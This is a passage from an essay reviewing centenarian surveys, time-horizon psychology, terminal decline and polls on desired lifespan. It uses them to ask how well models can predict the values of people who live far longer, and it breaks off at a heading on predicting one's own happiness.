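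The purpose questionnaire is mostly about the future, including people's plans and goals. People who feel they have done all there is to do score lower on one item. Arieli and Lee point out that someone close to 100 may feel this way and consider it an accomplishment. Part of the fall in purpose may therefore come from using a questionnaire that suits 70-year-olds better.

Wanting to go on living is different again, because it depends partly on how the person expects the coming months to go. *Social Support and Commitment to Life and Living* treats the will to live as distinct from other kinds of well-being, though they tend to occur together. The Portuguese figures fit this. On a 0-to-10 satisfaction scale, people who wanted to live longer averaged 6.9 and those who did not averaged 5.8, still above the midpoint. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), though only 78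 people had usable scores. Those who took no position averaged 6.8.

A preference model based only on satisfaction would predict that nearly everyone in Ourense was glad to be living so long, and would leave out their complaints about it. A model based only on purpose would show the thirty Americans' lives getting worse, although they were growing more satisfied. Measuring only the will to live would not show what people want to do with the time.

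At 250, Ruth could be pleased with the bogs she has restored, have no further projects, and still want to see a great-great-grandchild grow up. Her will to live matters most if a doctor offers her life-extending treatment, while her sense of purpose matters more if she is deciding whether to train for another career.

### The people missing from the results

The Portuguese team identified 291 people aged 100 or more. Fifty dropped out because they died or because relatives refused on their behalf, often due to dementia or other serious health problems. The team interviewed the remaining 241, but 120 had severe cognitive impairment or had not answered questions needed for the analysis. That left 121 people to analyze, or 42% of those identified.

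Of the 121 people who answered, about 31% wanted to live longer, plus or minus 8 percentage points of sampling error. The 170 missing people create far more uncertainty. The share among all 291 could be anywhere from 13%, if none of the missing wanted to live longer, to 71%, if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, and some of the missing had died or could no longer hold a view. But the people who could answer were presumably healthier than those who could not, and healthier people are more likely to want to live, so the true share may well be lower than 31%.

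In New York, the researchers sent 1,032 letters and reached 492 people or their families. Many of the others had died long before but were still on the voter register. Of the 320 people who were eligible, 116 agreed to take part and 204 refused, mostly because they were not interested. After further losses, 95 remained, and the team recruited 23 more through care providers and one by word of mouth. The interviews took two sessions of an hour and a half each, so the results are unlikely to reflect people who were too tired or too unhappy to talk to a stranger for that long.

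Large samples can shrink in the same way. Arieli and Lee started with 516 Americans who had lived to at least 98, and found that 86% enjoyed their lives when last asked. But their correlations between enjoyment and health at that age draw on only about 125 people.

### Answers from relatives and shorter questionnaires

Researchers can reduce these losses by letting someone else answer on a centenarian's behalf. *Data quality in centenarian research*, by Zaccaria, Falciola and colleagues (2025), describes a SWISS100 telephone survey in which 94 centenarians answered for themselves and 75 had a proxy, usually a son or daughter. Of the centenarians with a proxy, 76% lived in nursing homes, compared with 54% of those who answered for themselves. Leaving out the proxies would have skewed the sample towards people living at home.

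The proxies left only 4% of questions unanswered, but many of the 14 questions were easy ones, such as the centenarian's age and sex. Of the proxies, 29.3% left at least one question blank, and most of the blanks concerned depression, religious belief, the will to live and whether life had meaning. Proxies therefore gave the least help with the questions that matter most for predicting values. Among friends and care staff, 64% left something blank, compared with 20% of the centenarians' children.

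A complete answer may also be wrong. Zaccaria and colleagues counted missing answers but did not check whether proxies agreed with the people they spoke for. They cite an American study that found no significant difference between the average mental health ratings given by centenarians and by their proxies. But averages can match even when individual pairs disagree, because one daughter's overrating of her mother's mood can offset another family's son underrating his father's.

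Relatives can report on care more easily than on goals. *Providers, Functions, and Adequacy of Care among Centenarians* (Masotti, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2024) drew on reports about 275 people in SWISS100, roughly twice as many as in the analyses of goals and satisfaction. In Ourense, informants also answered some of the satisfaction questions. More than half of the participants there had moderate cognitive impairment or dementia, so the 96.2% figure partly reflects how satisfied other people thought they were.

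Researchers have also simplified the questions, since many centenarians struggle with long lists of possible answers. This makes the results hard to compare.

| Study | Possible answers to each satisfaction question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal (Araújo and colleagues) | Three: no, in between, yes | Average 6.5 out of 10 |
| New York (Jopp and colleagues) | Five, from "not at all" to "very much" | Average 2.1 out of 4 |
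| Switzerland, ages 65 to 101 (Ihle and colleagues) | Seven, from −3 to +3 | Average 1.4 |

On a scale where the lowest possible score is 0% and the highest is 100%, these averages are 65%, 52% and 73%. This isn't good evidence that New Yorkers are the least satisfied, because people use a three-point scale differently from a seven-point one. With three options, someone whose satisfaction falls from very high to fairly high may answer "yes" both times.

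The cut-off matters as much as the scale. The New York figure of 66% counts people who were at least moderately satisfied. Including those who were "a little" satisfied would raise it to 91%, not far below the Ourense figure.

### Survivors of one generation

Very few people live long enough to take part in these studies. Lindberg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Swedish centenarian health*, used national registers to follow all 26,146 people in Sweden who turned 100 between 1990 and 2022. Even in the most recent group, born in 1922, only 2.0% of women and 0.5% of men reached 100.

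The survivors may have differed from other people long before they were old. Arieli and Lee cite a Dutch study in which people who reached 100 had rated their lives more highly at 85 than those who died sooner. They also cite research that links strong optimism to a life 11% to 15% longer. According to Araújo and colleagues, the will to live also predicts survival among older people.

Selection of this kind can look like a change in values. Suppose half of all 85-year-olds want to live much longer and half do not, and nobody ever changes their mind. If 9% of the first group reach 100 but only 3% of the second, three quarters of the centenarians will want to live longer. A researcher comparing the two ages could wrongly conclude that people become more likely to want a longer life as they age. Following the same people over time, as the American study did, avoids this mistake, but the results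 still describe only the kind of person who lives to 98.

The participants in each country also belong to roughly the same generation. The Portuguese centenarians were children during the First World War and its aftermath, and almost half had no formal schooling. In Ourense, 89% had no more than primary education, and 94% said they had worked a lot or quite a lot. Feeling worthless when one can no longer work could result from great age or from a life on a small farm. Researchers cannot separate these explanations with a survey done in a single year, because everyone aged 100 was born at about the same time. Araújo and colleagues similarly suggest that the frequent mentions of God may reflect the importance of the Church when these people were young.

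Later generations of centenarians already differ from earlier ones. In Sweden, the share taking at least five kinds of medicine rose from about half in 2006 to about 80% in 2022, and recorded illness became more common. Lindberg and colleagues attribute this partly to better diagnosis and partly to treatments that keep sick people alive longer. A preference model fitted to the centenarians of 2006 might therefore be slightly out of date for those of 2022, let alone for people aged 200.

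### Errors in recorded ages

Some people recorded as extremely old are younger than their documents say, or dead. Even a low error rate matters, because people in their eighties far outnumber those past 100. Suppose a country has 100,000 people aged 80 and 1,000 aged 100, and officials have recorded one in every thousand 80-year-olds as 100. The country will appear to have 1,100 people aged 100, but about 9% of them will be 80.

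At higher ages, the errors can outnumber the genuine cases. If the same country has 30,000 people aged 90 and five who are genuinely 110, the same error rate produces 30 false 110-year-olds, so only one in seven people recorded as 110 would really be that age.

Saul Newman argued in 2019 that errors and pension fraud account for many of the world's recorded supercentenarians, people aged 110 or older. He found that the number of supercentenarian records fell by 69% to 82% when American states introduced birth certificates. Demographers who study long-lived regions have replied that they check recorded ages against civil and church records and the birth dates of relatives, much as the French and Swiss team did for Jeanne Calment.

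Research on values could make extreme age look easier than it is if younger people are wrongly included in the oldest group. This is probably a minor problem in the Portuguese study, because the team checked identity documents against wedding dates and the births of children. It would be more serious in a set of interviews with reported 115-year-olds, where a single false case could make up a large part of the sample.

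### Long lives with little time left

At 100, a Swede can expect to live about two more years. Around 35% of women and 40% of men that age die within one year. Any dissatisfaction at 100 may therefore come mostly from the decline that often precedes death, or from knowing that little time is left, rather than from the number of years already lived.

These studies support the modest conclusion that a century of life does not by itself exhaust people's goals or their wish to go on living, because some people past 100 still have both, even in poor health. The people who no longer want to go on living are weaker evidence that long life does exhaust them. They complain of tedium and uselessness, but also of pain, dependency and having to live in a nursing home. A healthy 200-year-old might well share the first two complaints but need not have the others.

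The 50 Portuguese centenarians who rated their health as good come closest to radical longevity. Of these, 42% wanted to live longer and 18% did not. But they may have meant that their health was good for a person of 101. In New York, 67% of participants called their health good or better, although participants had nearly five illnesses on average. Wanting to live longer also did not necessarily mean wanting many more years. One person in Portugal hoped to reach at least 103, and another would have been happy with a month or two more.

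## Separating the effects of age, health and time left

The tedium that some centenarians describe could come from the number of years they have lived, from poor health or from having little time left. So could any other difference between the old and the young. Today these three causes nearly always occur together, so comparing age groups does not separate their effects. Radical longevity would separate them, because people could have lived many years and still be healthy, with many more years left.

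### How the cause decides the prediction

Suppose researchers score how much priority people give to emotional closeness, on a scale from 0 to 100. Somebody with a high score would rather spend an evening with a sister than with an interesting stranger. A 25-year-old with 60 years left scores 40, and a 75-year-old with 10 years left scores 65. One rule makes age the cause:

priority = 27.5 + 0.5 × age.

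Another makes it time left:

priority = 70 − 0.5 × years left.

Both rules fit exactly, as the two rules about friendship did in the earlier made-up survey. People may instead respond to the share of their life they have already lived. Both people here will die at 85, so a third rule, "27.5 + 42.5 × share of life already lived", also fits exactly. The rules give very different answers for a 150-year-old with 60 years left, and for Ruth, who is 60 and has 400 years left.

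| Person | Age rule | Time-left rule | Share-of-life rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25, 60 years left | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Aged 75, 10 years left | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Aged 150, 60 years left | 102.5 | 40 | 58 |
| Ruth, aged 60, 400 years left | 57.5 | −130 | 33 |

The age rule predicts a score above the scale's maximum for the 150-year-old, so it must stop holding somewhere between 75 and 150. The time-left rule predicts the same score for the 150-year-old as for the 25-year-old.

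Whether a case is out-of-distribution therefore depends on which variable has the causal effect. If only time left matters, the 150-year-old is an ordinary case, because the data include somebody with 60 years left, but if age matters, the same person is twice as old as anyone in the data. Ruth is an ordinary 60-year-old under the age rule, but applying the time-left rule to her means extrapolating from 60 years to 400, which gives an impossible answer.

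Values probably have several causes at once, which makes prediction harder. A rule that gives half the weight to age and half to time left also fits both people, and predicts 71 for the 150-year-old. Shifting a tenth of the weight from one cause to the other changes that prediction by about six points. As in the friendship survey, we could not determine the right weights by collecting more data of the same kind, a problem statisticians call a failure of identifiability.

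Health is another possible explanation. If the 25-year-old scores 90 for health and the 75-year-old scores 40, then the rule "85 − 0.5 × health" fits as well as the others. For a 150-year-old whose health is 90, it predicts 40, just as the time-left rule does. So for most healthy long lives, telling the effect of years lived apart from the other two matters more than telling health apart from time left. The latter distinction would matter for a healthy 200-year-old who expects to die next year.

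In real data, age and years left are nearly as hard to separate. *Longitudinal associations between time perspective and life satisfaction across adulthood* (Wirth, Wettstein and Rothermund, 2024) used questionnaires that 459 Germans, aged 30 to 80 at the start, filled in over ten years. The researchers calculated years left by subtracting each participant's current age from the age they expected to reach. Years left and age had a correlation of −0.89, where −1 would mean that one could be calculated exactly from the other. With a correlation that strong, separating their effects takes roughly five times as many people as it would if the two were unrelated.

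Wirth and colleagues fitted two models of life satisfaction, one that included age and another that included years left. Each explained 21% of the variation, so we can't choose between them by fit. But their predictions differ for long lives. The average participant was 54 and expected about 27 more years. For an otherwise average person aged 150 with 60 years left, the age model predicts satisfaction nearly 1 point higher than the average participant's, on a scale from 0 to 4, while the time-left model predicts it about a quarter of a point lower.

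Following the same people for longer doesn't separate the effects of age and time left, because with each year they age, they have one year less to live. The two effects can be separated only when something, such as a diagnosis or a cure, changes how long a person expects to live.

### Why time left might matter

Socioemotional selectivity theory, developed by the Stanford psychologist Laura Carstensen, is the best-known theory that treats age as a stand-in for time left. *Taking time seriously* (Carstensen, Isaacowitz and Charles, 1999) divides people's social goals into two broad groups, acquiring knowledge and regulating emotion. A conference dinner with strangers may be dull or awkward but could lead to a job in five years, whereas dinner with an old friend is rewarding that same evening.

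People also keep track of how much life they think they have left, which psychologists call their time horizon. When the horizon is distant, people have many years to use what they learn, so they put up with awkward dinners to learn from them. As it gets closer, they have less time to use new knowledge, and emotional goals take priority. They let acquaintances drift away and keep the friends and relatives who mean most to them. The theory also predicts that this change improves emotional life, because people attend more to their feelings and get better at managing them.

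This fits how social life changes with age. People know fewer others as they get older, but they mostly lose acquaintances. *Emotion in the Second Half of Life* (Carstensen and Charles, 1998) reports that older people have about as many very close relationships as before. Poor health doesn't explain the losses, which start early in adulthood, when few people are ill.

On this theory, age alone does not make people prefer old friends. A 150-year-old with 60 years left should be about as keen to meet strangers as a young adult.

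### Experiments with imagined time

Researchers can ask people to imagine having more or fewer years left, since they can't give them more. Carstensen and her colleagues asked people to imagine having 30 minutes free and wanting company. People then chose between an immediate family member, the author of a book they had just read, and a recent acquaintance with whom they seemed to have a lot in common. The family member offers closeness, the author offers information, and the acquaintance might become a friend.

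In a 1990 study by Fredrickson and Carstensen, older Americans preferred to spend time with a family member, and younger ones did not. When the researchers asked everyone to imagine that they would soon move across the country alone, the younger people preferred the family member as strongly as the older people did.

Fung, Carstensen and Lutz (1999) repeated the task in Hong Kong, with emigration as the imagined ending. Carstensen and Charles report the same pattern there. Older people preferred familiar partners more than younger people did, and younger people came to prefer them too when they imagined emigrating. The result therefore isn't peculiar to American families.

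The most useful part of the 1999 work for radical longevity is a further experiment in the United States that lengthened the time participants imagined having left. They imagined a phone call from their doctor about a medical advance that would almost certainly give them 20 more years than they had expected, in relatively good health. Without the imagined call, older people strongly preferred the family member and younger people did not. With it, the older people's preference disappeared, and the two groups' choices were indistinguishable.

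The age rule can't explain the change, because nobody in the experiment became younger. The time-left rule doesn't quite explain it either, at least as a straight line. Both age groups gained 20 years, so a straight-line rule would lower both groups' scores by 10 points and leave the gap between them unchanged. The gap can close only if extra years affect people less when they already have plenty left. People may respond mainly to whether their future feels open or short. That would help in predicting Ruth's values, because having 400 years left might then feel much like having 60, and her predicted score would not fall to an absurd −130.

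The imaginary doctor promised good health along with the extra years, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Choosing one companion from three is also a coarse measure, because two groups can make the same choices while wanting different things.

APS's *Bring the Family Address* describes a similar result that Carstensen found with advertisements. One version of a camera advert read "Capture the unexplored world" and another read "Capture those special moments". Older people liked the second, emotional version better than younger people did, and remembered the product better. When some participants imagined the same 20 extra years, the age difference in liking disappeared.

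Real endings have effects like those of imagined ones. Carstensen and Charles describe a study of men of the same age, some of whom had HIV. The men sorted descriptions of people by how they would feel spending time with them, and emotion mattered more to those closer to death. In a study illustrated in Macmillan's *Turning to Family as Death Approaches*, both young and older cancer patients tended to choose a family member for the free half-hour, whereas healthy people's choices differed by age. *COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation* notes that younger people's preferences came to resemble older people's during Hong Kong's SARS epidemic in 2003 and shortly after the September 11 attacks.

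Serious illness makes people tired and dependent, so patients might choose family because they need help. SARS and the attacks left most people healthy, but frightened people may want their relatives for comfort no matter how long they expect to live. None of these cases isolates the effect of time left. Together, though, they make it unlikely that a preference for family comes only from having lived a long time, since many of the people who showed it were young.

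### Where the evidence gets weaker

People choosing from a short list can't say what they would do with extra years. Man and Turliuc (2024), in *The Effect of Future Time Perspective on Emotions and Personal Goals*, asked 120 Romanians an open question instead. Participants named their most important goal, then imagined that a drug had lengthened their life by 20 years or shortened it by 10, and named a goal again. The results for the longer life were these, in percentages of each group:

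| | Knowledge | Own well-being | Supporting others | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older people, usual future | 2 | 53 | 28 | 17 |
| Older people, 20 more years | 10 | 30 | 43 | 17 |
| Younger people, usual future | 70 | 2 | 15 | 13 |
| Younger people, 20 more years | 43 | 10 | 47 | 0 |

Only three of the 30 older people (10%) wanted to use the extra time to learn something. Others chose longer emotional projects, such as adopting an orphan or bringing up a grandchild. The younger people became less interested in knowledge when they had more time, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Man and Turliuc suggest that the study's design could partly explain these results. Everybody answered the ordinary question first, so the second answer may just have been their second most important goal. They also had to imagine discussing the goal with a relative, which may have brought family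 to mind.

Even so, the adopted orphan is a warning that a person can have the time horizon of a 40-year-old but use that time differently. A preference model that correctly predicted Ruth's openness to strangers at age 250 could still be wrong about how she would spend a free decade.

Results also vary when researchers make people feel that their time is limited. *Contrasting the Effects of Mortality Salience and Future Time Limitation* (2020) randomly assigned 438 people to six conditions, some of which made them think of their future as limited. In those conditions, older people gave more to those who were close to them and shared their outlook, while younger people didn't change. *Future Time Perspective in Occupational Teams* found that older workers were no keener than younger ones on familiar teams, and that they leaned towards new teams after the researchers adjusted for how much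 working future people felt they had. If that result holds up, having lived longer may make people more interested in novelty when they don't feel that their future is short.

The claim about happiness has less support. Chu and Carstensen (2022), in *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory*, acknowledge that several studies found no gain in well-being from a shorter time horizon, and that some found a loss. Wirth and colleagues likewise report that earlier studies following people over time did not link a shrinking horizon to greater well-being. In their own data, people with more concrete plans for the future were more satisfied, and this held equally for older and younger people. The link was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in how concrete people's plans were went with an increase of about a quarter of a standard deviation in satisfaction.

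Some of the trouble may come from the questionnaire. Many of these studies use a scale that Carstensen and Frieder Lang wrote in 1996. People rate how far they agree with statements such as "Most of my life lies ahead of me", which is about time. But another statement is "I could do anything I want in my future", and someone who is poor, ill or depressed might disagree with that even at 25. If so, low scores partly measure bad circumstances, which would help explain why they go with low well-being.

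"Emotional goals" is a loose term too. Fung and Fung (2024), in *Emotionally Meaningful Goals in Late Adulthood*, reviewed three decades of studies and found that researchers had measured such goals in several ways, most often as a preference for positive things over negative ones. Other studies measured a preference for people one is close to. These preferences can conflict, as when someone visits a dying brother every day even though the visits are sad, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

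### Rival explanations for older people's positivity

Compared with younger people, older people tend to notice and remember positive things more than negative ones. Psychologists call this the positivity effect. If a short time horizon causes it, shortening a young person's time horizon should produce it.

Zsoldos and Hot, in *Limited time horizons lead to the positivity effect in attention* (2024), led 40 of 92 people aged 18 to 23 to see their time as limited, then compared both groups of young people with 31 people aged 75 to 93. On each trial, pictures appeared, followed by a dot. People respond faster to a dot that appears where they were already looking, so the response times show which picture had caught their attention. The older people and those 40 young people paid more attention to positive pictures than to negative ones, but the other young people did not. This bias was unrelated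 to how participants felt during the task, so the experiment supports the theory's claim about attention but not its claim about happiness.

In *About time?*, Kennedy and Mather (2026) got a different result with more people and a faster task. Across three experiments, 926 students looked for a rotated landscape in a stream of pictures that changed ten times a second. An emotional picture shortly before the target makes people miss it. Earlier work had found that positive pictures distract older people more than they distract younger ones, and that negative pictures distract them less. Before the task, some students wrote about how they would live if they expected to reach 120, and others about having six healthy months left. The writing made no difference to which pictures distracted them.

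The third experiment added a memory test because an earlier study had found that young people remember more positive pictures after imagining a short future. Kennedy and Mather found no such effect overall. Students who imagined the six months first showed the reverse, remembering fewer positive pictures than negative ones.

The writing exercise may never have changed anyone's time horizon. In the first experiment, students rated how open their future seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had imagined living to 120 averaged 4.78, and those who had imagined having six months left averaged 4.82. They gave these ratings after the picture task, so an effect could have worn off by then. Several students who imagined living to 120 also wrote that they would spend the time with loved ones, which was the answer expected from people with little time left.

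Kennedy and Mather describe other explanations for the positivity effect. One is that negative information is harder to process, so older people automatically shut it out. Mather has also proposed that the ageing brain dampens an overactive arousal system, with positivity as a side effect. Both explanations attribute the effect to the condition of the brain, so a 150-year-old with the brain of a healthy 40-year-old should not show it. The time-horizon theory predicts the same if that person has decades left. The explanations predict different results if medicine keeps bodies young for 150 years but lets brains age.

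All the experiments with extra time share a more basic weakness, which is that participants only imagine the extra years. A 70-year-old who imagines 20 more still has 70 years of memories, habits and losses, and has had only a few minutes to get used to the idea. The experiments can show something about how people react to the prospect of a longer future, but not how living through those years would change them.

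### Decline in the years before death

Actual closeness to death has effects separate from those of a person's sense of how much time is left. Many people lose function or well-being faster in their last years. This is called terminal decline, and it can easily be mistaken for an effect of age.

Suppose everyone rates their life at 8 out of 10 until five years before they die, and at 5 from then on. If 10% of 70-year-olds and 60% of 90-year-olds are in their last five years, average satisfaction is 7.7 at 70 and 6.2 at 90. Average satisfaction declines gradually with age, although age itself has no effect and each person's satisfaction drops all at once. Extending a straight line through the two averages predicts a satisfaction of 1.7 at age 150, but a 150-year-old with 60 years left would rate their life at 8.

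Researchers can avoid this mistake by lining up people's records on the date of death and counting backwards. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Trajectories of psychological and social well-being preceding death*, using data from 1,971 older people in and around Chicago who answered the same questions every year for up to 22 years. Of these, 1,119 died during the study, at an average age of about 90. For each measure, the team looked for a point before death when change sped up.

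Purpose in life started to fall faster about 11 years before death, and participation in mentally stimulating activities, such as reading and playing chess, at 10 years. Symptoms of depression began to rise faster at 9 years, and loneliness at 6.

The dates of these turning points are approximate. Wang and colleagues initially placed each one where people who died began to differ significantly from people who survived, which depends partly on the size of the study. The survivors were nearly 84 on average at their last interview, so some were presumably also in terminal decline, which would make the difference show up late. The early differences are also small. Thirteen years before death, purpose was 0.14 points lower on a scale from 1 to 5.

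Although these dates are rough, they put a typical centenarian, who has only about two years left, well inside the period of decline on every measure. The thirty Americans whose sense of purpose fell as they approached 98 might therefore have been going through terminal decline, and so might the Swiss people over 90 who were slightly less satisfied than those just under 90. A healthy 150-year-old with 60 years left would be about five decades away from terminal decline.

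Hardly anyone knows that they will die in 11 years, so awareness of death probably doesn't cause the early part of this decline. Illness is a likelier cause. This also helps explain why nearness to death can seem both to improve and to worsen people's emotional lives. Carstensen and Charles hold that emotional well-being lasts until very late, when disability overwhelms it.

If illness causes the decline, the decline could change as medicine changes. *Historical Changes in Terminal Decline in Well-Being Among Japanese Older Adults* (Nakagawa, Hueluer and colleagues, 2025) compared 668 people who died between 1987 and 1999 with 668 who died between 2000 and 2012, matched for sex and age at death. The final decline should be steeper in the later group if people now stay well until shortly before they die, but more gradual if medicine keeps sick people alive for longer.

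On average, life satisfaction was at the same level in both groups and fell at the same rate. But in the later group it depended more on physical health, and people with a lot of disease were less satisfied and declined faster. A preference model fitted to people who died in the 1990s would therefore have given health too little weight for people who died a decade later, even though it would have predicted the average correctly.

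Predictions about radical longevity depend heavily on how people come to live so long. A treatment that prevents disease would keep a 150-year-old out of terminal decline until shortly before death, while one that only stops sick people from dying could stretch the decline over decades.

### What only the years themselves could do

Some effects might come purely from the number of years a person has lived. Good health and a long future would not prevent them, and experiments that ask people to imagine having more or less time left could not reveal them.

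Habituation is an obvious candidate. People respond less to things they have experienced many times, and philosophers have argued that boredom is eventually inevitable. How much this should worry us depends on how fast habituation happens. Suppose a pleasure loses 5% of its remaining strength every year. After 50 years only 8% is left, so nearly all the damage would already be visible in ordinary old people, and another century could do little more harm. If it loses half a percent a year, 78% is left after 50 years and 47% after 150. Such a slow loss would be hard to notice in anyone alive today but could matter a lot at 200. The centenarians who still have goals are therefore good evidence against fast habituation, but poor evidence against the slow kind.

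Bereavements also accumulate over a life, but age may be a poor measure of how many a person has had. The only 150-year-old in the world would have lost everyone they knew at 30. In a society where most people reach 210, a 150-year-old might have lost fewer friends than an 85-year-old has now. Researchers could already study repeated loss by comparing people who, when young, lost many relatives in a war or an epidemic with people of the same age who did not.

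A third candidate is the feeling of having lost touch with modern times, which Wirth and colleagues measured on a scale from 0 to 12. Over the study's ten years, it rose by about a tenth of a point a year in people who started at 54, and about twice as fast in those who started at 80. The rise may not be an effect of living longer, because in 2009 the 80-year-olds felt no more out of touch than the 30-year-olds. If every year of life added a tenth of a point, the 80-year-olds should have started about five points higher. Perhaps people of all ages came to feel more out of touch between 2009 and 2019, or perhaps the generations differed to begin with.

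Better data could separate some of these causes. A genetic test can reveal a fatal inherited disease years before any symptoms, so people who have just had a positive result differ from those with a negative one mainly in how long they expect to live. Comparing their goals would separate the effect of time left from that of health, though the shock of the news could also affect their goals in the first months. The closest real counterpart to the imaginary phone call may be the arrival of effective HIV treatment in the mid-1990s, which gave many patients decades of life they had stopped expecting. Their diaries and interviews from those years could show whether they looked for new people and new skills. Because their health improved at the same time, this evidence would not separate time left from health, but it would show how goals changed in people whose past was the same.

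Isolating the effect of years lived is harder. Researchers would need people of 70 and 90 with the same health, the same number of years left to expect, and similar numbers of bereavements. Such pairs must be rare, since very few 90-year-olds can expect 15 more years. The two groups would also have grown up 20 years apart, so researchers would have to repeat the study on later generations to rule out differences of upbringing. Finding no difference between the two ages would be evidence against any effect of years lived that is large enough to show within 20 years. A slower effect could still exist, and researchers could not test for it properly until people reached 130 in good health.

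## Asking people what they would want from a longer life

It will be a long time before anyone can study healthy 130-year-olds, but pollsters can already ask people how long they would like to live. The answers are the best evidence of what people now want for their own future. Researchers and journalists also tend to read them as forecasts of what people would want at 120 or 200. The accuracy of those forecasts depends on how well people can predict what they will want later in life.

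### How long people say they want to live

In September 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 8,750 US adults, "If you had a choice, until what age would you want to live?" The average answer was 91 and the median was 90, according to Pew's *On average, Americans want to live until they’re 91* and its detailed results. 29% wanted to reach at least 100, including 6% who named an age from 101 to 120 and 5% who named 121 or older.

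These figures imply that about 18% of people answered exactly 100. Many of them were probably choosing a milestone rather than working out how much life they wanted.

The answer box did not accept numbers above 200. A message told anyone who typed a higher number to enter 200 if they wanted to live for 200 years or more, so a person who wanted 210 years and a person who wanted 10,000 gave the same answer. The limit also lowers the average. If 2% of those who answered had been thinking of 1,000 when they entered 200, the true average would be 107, although the median would still be 90. The survey shows that about one American in twenty wants radical longevity, but not how long those people want to live.

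Older people also tend to name later ages. Skirbekk, Langballe and Strand (2021), in *Preferred life expectancy and the association with hypothetical adverse life scenarios*, interviewed 825 Norwegians aged 60 and over. On average, those in their early sixties wanted to live to 90, and those over 85 wanted to live to 96. Buder and Biró (2026), in *Longevity*, report a survey of 5,000 people in five countries, in which the desired age rose with respondents' age everywhere except Japan. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since an 88-year-old who wants to go on living can't answer 85. People who want long lives may also be more likely to survive. But the pattern would also fit people putting off the date as it gets closer, as would the Portuguese centenarians who still wanted more time. Someone who answers "90" at 60 may not be predicting that they will have had enough by then.

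### How the wording changes the answer

For *Living to 120 and Beyond*, Pew Research Center had asked 2,012 Americans in 2013 about their ideal lifespan, with much the same result. The median was 90, and 9% wanted to live past 100. Pew also asked the same people whether they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120, and 38% said yes while 56% said no. So at least 29% of the sample wanted treatment to reach 120 but had not named an ideal age above 100.

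Most respondents did not say they would want the treatments, yet 68% thought that most other people would. They may still have been right about what other people wanted, because half the sample (51%) thought such treatments would be bad for society, which might make some people reluctant to admit to wanting them. Many respondents were also forming an opinion on the spot, since 54% had never heard of the idea.

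Pew deliberately left open how healthy people would be at 120. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, tested how much health matters to the answer. In an online survey of 1,500 people, 57.4% wanted to live to 120 or longer without a guarantee of good health, and 74.4% did with one. In a separate survey of 1,000 people, who could choose 85, 120, 150 or an unlimited life, 79.7% chose 120 or more if they stayed young in both mind and body. About 42% chose an unlimited life.

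| Question | Share wanting the longer life |
|---|---|
| Ideal lifespan, any number (Pew, 2013) | 9% above 100 |
| Age you would want to live to, up to 200 (Pew, 2025) | 11% above 100 |
| Treatments to reach at least 120 (Pew, 2013) | 38% yes |
| Lifespan with no promise of health (Donner and colleagues, 1,500 people) | 57.4% at 120 or more |
| Lifespan with health guaranteed (Donner and colleagues, 1,500 people) | 74.4% at 120 or more |
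| Lifespan with a youthful mind and body (Donner and colleagues, 1,000 people) | 79.7% at 120 or more |

Wording doesn't account for all of this range, because the samples also differed. Pew's were nationally representative, while Donner and colleagues used commercial online panels. One member of that team worked for a foundation that promotes longer healthy lives. The list of answers probably mattered too, since someone who wanted to live to 95 had to choose between 85 and 120.

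Later writers have made the effect of health look larger than it is. *Bridging expectations and science*, a review of longevity treatments, reports that 65.3% wanted to die at 85 "without health guarantees", but those people were considering a youthful mind or a youthful body, not both. Many people would find that worse than ordinary ageing. In the 1,500-person survey, which is a fairer comparison, the guarantee added 17 percentage points.

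That gap suggests that many people who hear "120 years" picture decades of frailty unless told otherwise. Many people are gloomy even about ordinary old age. Ipsos' *Attitudes To Ageing 2025* found that 57% of people across 32 countries were not looking forward to it. In a Hungarian survey, *Subjective expectations regarding ageing*, people expected their health at 80 to score 0.554 on a scale where 1 is full health. Participants aged 75 to 84 averaged 0.820, although those well enough to fill in an online survey were probably healthier than most people their age.

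People also seem to picture extra years as extra retirement. When Buder and Biró asked participants how they would use additional healthy years, they mostly chose leisure, travel, family and friends, and only 13% of Americans and 9% of Germans were interested in working for longer. *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) reports that 16% of 1,000 Americans surveyed would delay retirement in return for ten more healthy years. These people were probably not imagining the 135 years of retirement that someone who retires at 65 and lives to 200 would have to fill and pay for.

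Recent polls often exclude radical longevity by design. McKeever reports that 64% of Americans would choose a shorter life without decline over a longer one with frailty, but a healthy life of 200 years was not an option. Of the same people, 61% said they would pause their biological age. Verasight's *More Americans pick 90 or older as the right age to die* (2026) offered "90 or older" as its highest answer, and the 44.6% who chose it could include both people who want to live to 91 and people who never want to die. In Russia, ФОМ's *Увеличение продолжительности жизни* (a 2026 poll on extending life) reported that 68% either saw no advantage to humanity in lives of 120 or 150 years or gave no answer, a figure that combines opponents with people who didn't know.

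### What people imagine when they imagine being 200

Even a perfectly worded question requires people to imagine the life it describes. Tausen, Csordas and Macrae (2020), in *The Mental Landscape of Imagining Life Beyond the Current Life Span*, asked 500 people recruited online to suppose that treatments could keep them fit in mind and body at any age. Each person then spent 30 seconds imagining a Monday morning at work, at their present age or at 120, 150, 201 or 501. Afterwards they rated, from 0 to 100, how much the person they imagined felt like themselves.

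| Imagined age | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Present age | 82 |
| 120 | 74 |
| 150 | 72 |
| 201 | 67 |
| 501 | 70 |

People found the distant scenes as vivid as the present ones, but felt less connected to the person in them. The 300 years between 201 and 501 made no significant difference. Tausen and colleagues think the ratings depend more on how hypothetical a scene seems than on how far away it is. People may also picture the same vaguely futuristic office in both cases, and if so, we learn nothing more by asking about 500 than by asking about 200. Nobody in these experiments imagined being an ordinary 80-year-old, so we can't tell from the results whether a radically longer life feels any stranger than normal old age.

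In another experiment, participants imagined an average day at 180 and then wrote how long they would like to live if they did not age. Among those who gave a number, the median was 137.5 years for online workers and only 100 for students at a religious university. So some people want an ordinary lifespan even without ageing. Of 38 people recruited at a conference on reversing ageing, 58% wanted to live forever, and they felt about as connected to themselves at 180 as other people felt to their present selves. Familiarity with the idea may have strengthened that connection, or people who already felt it may have been more likely to attend.

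### Predicting one's own happiness

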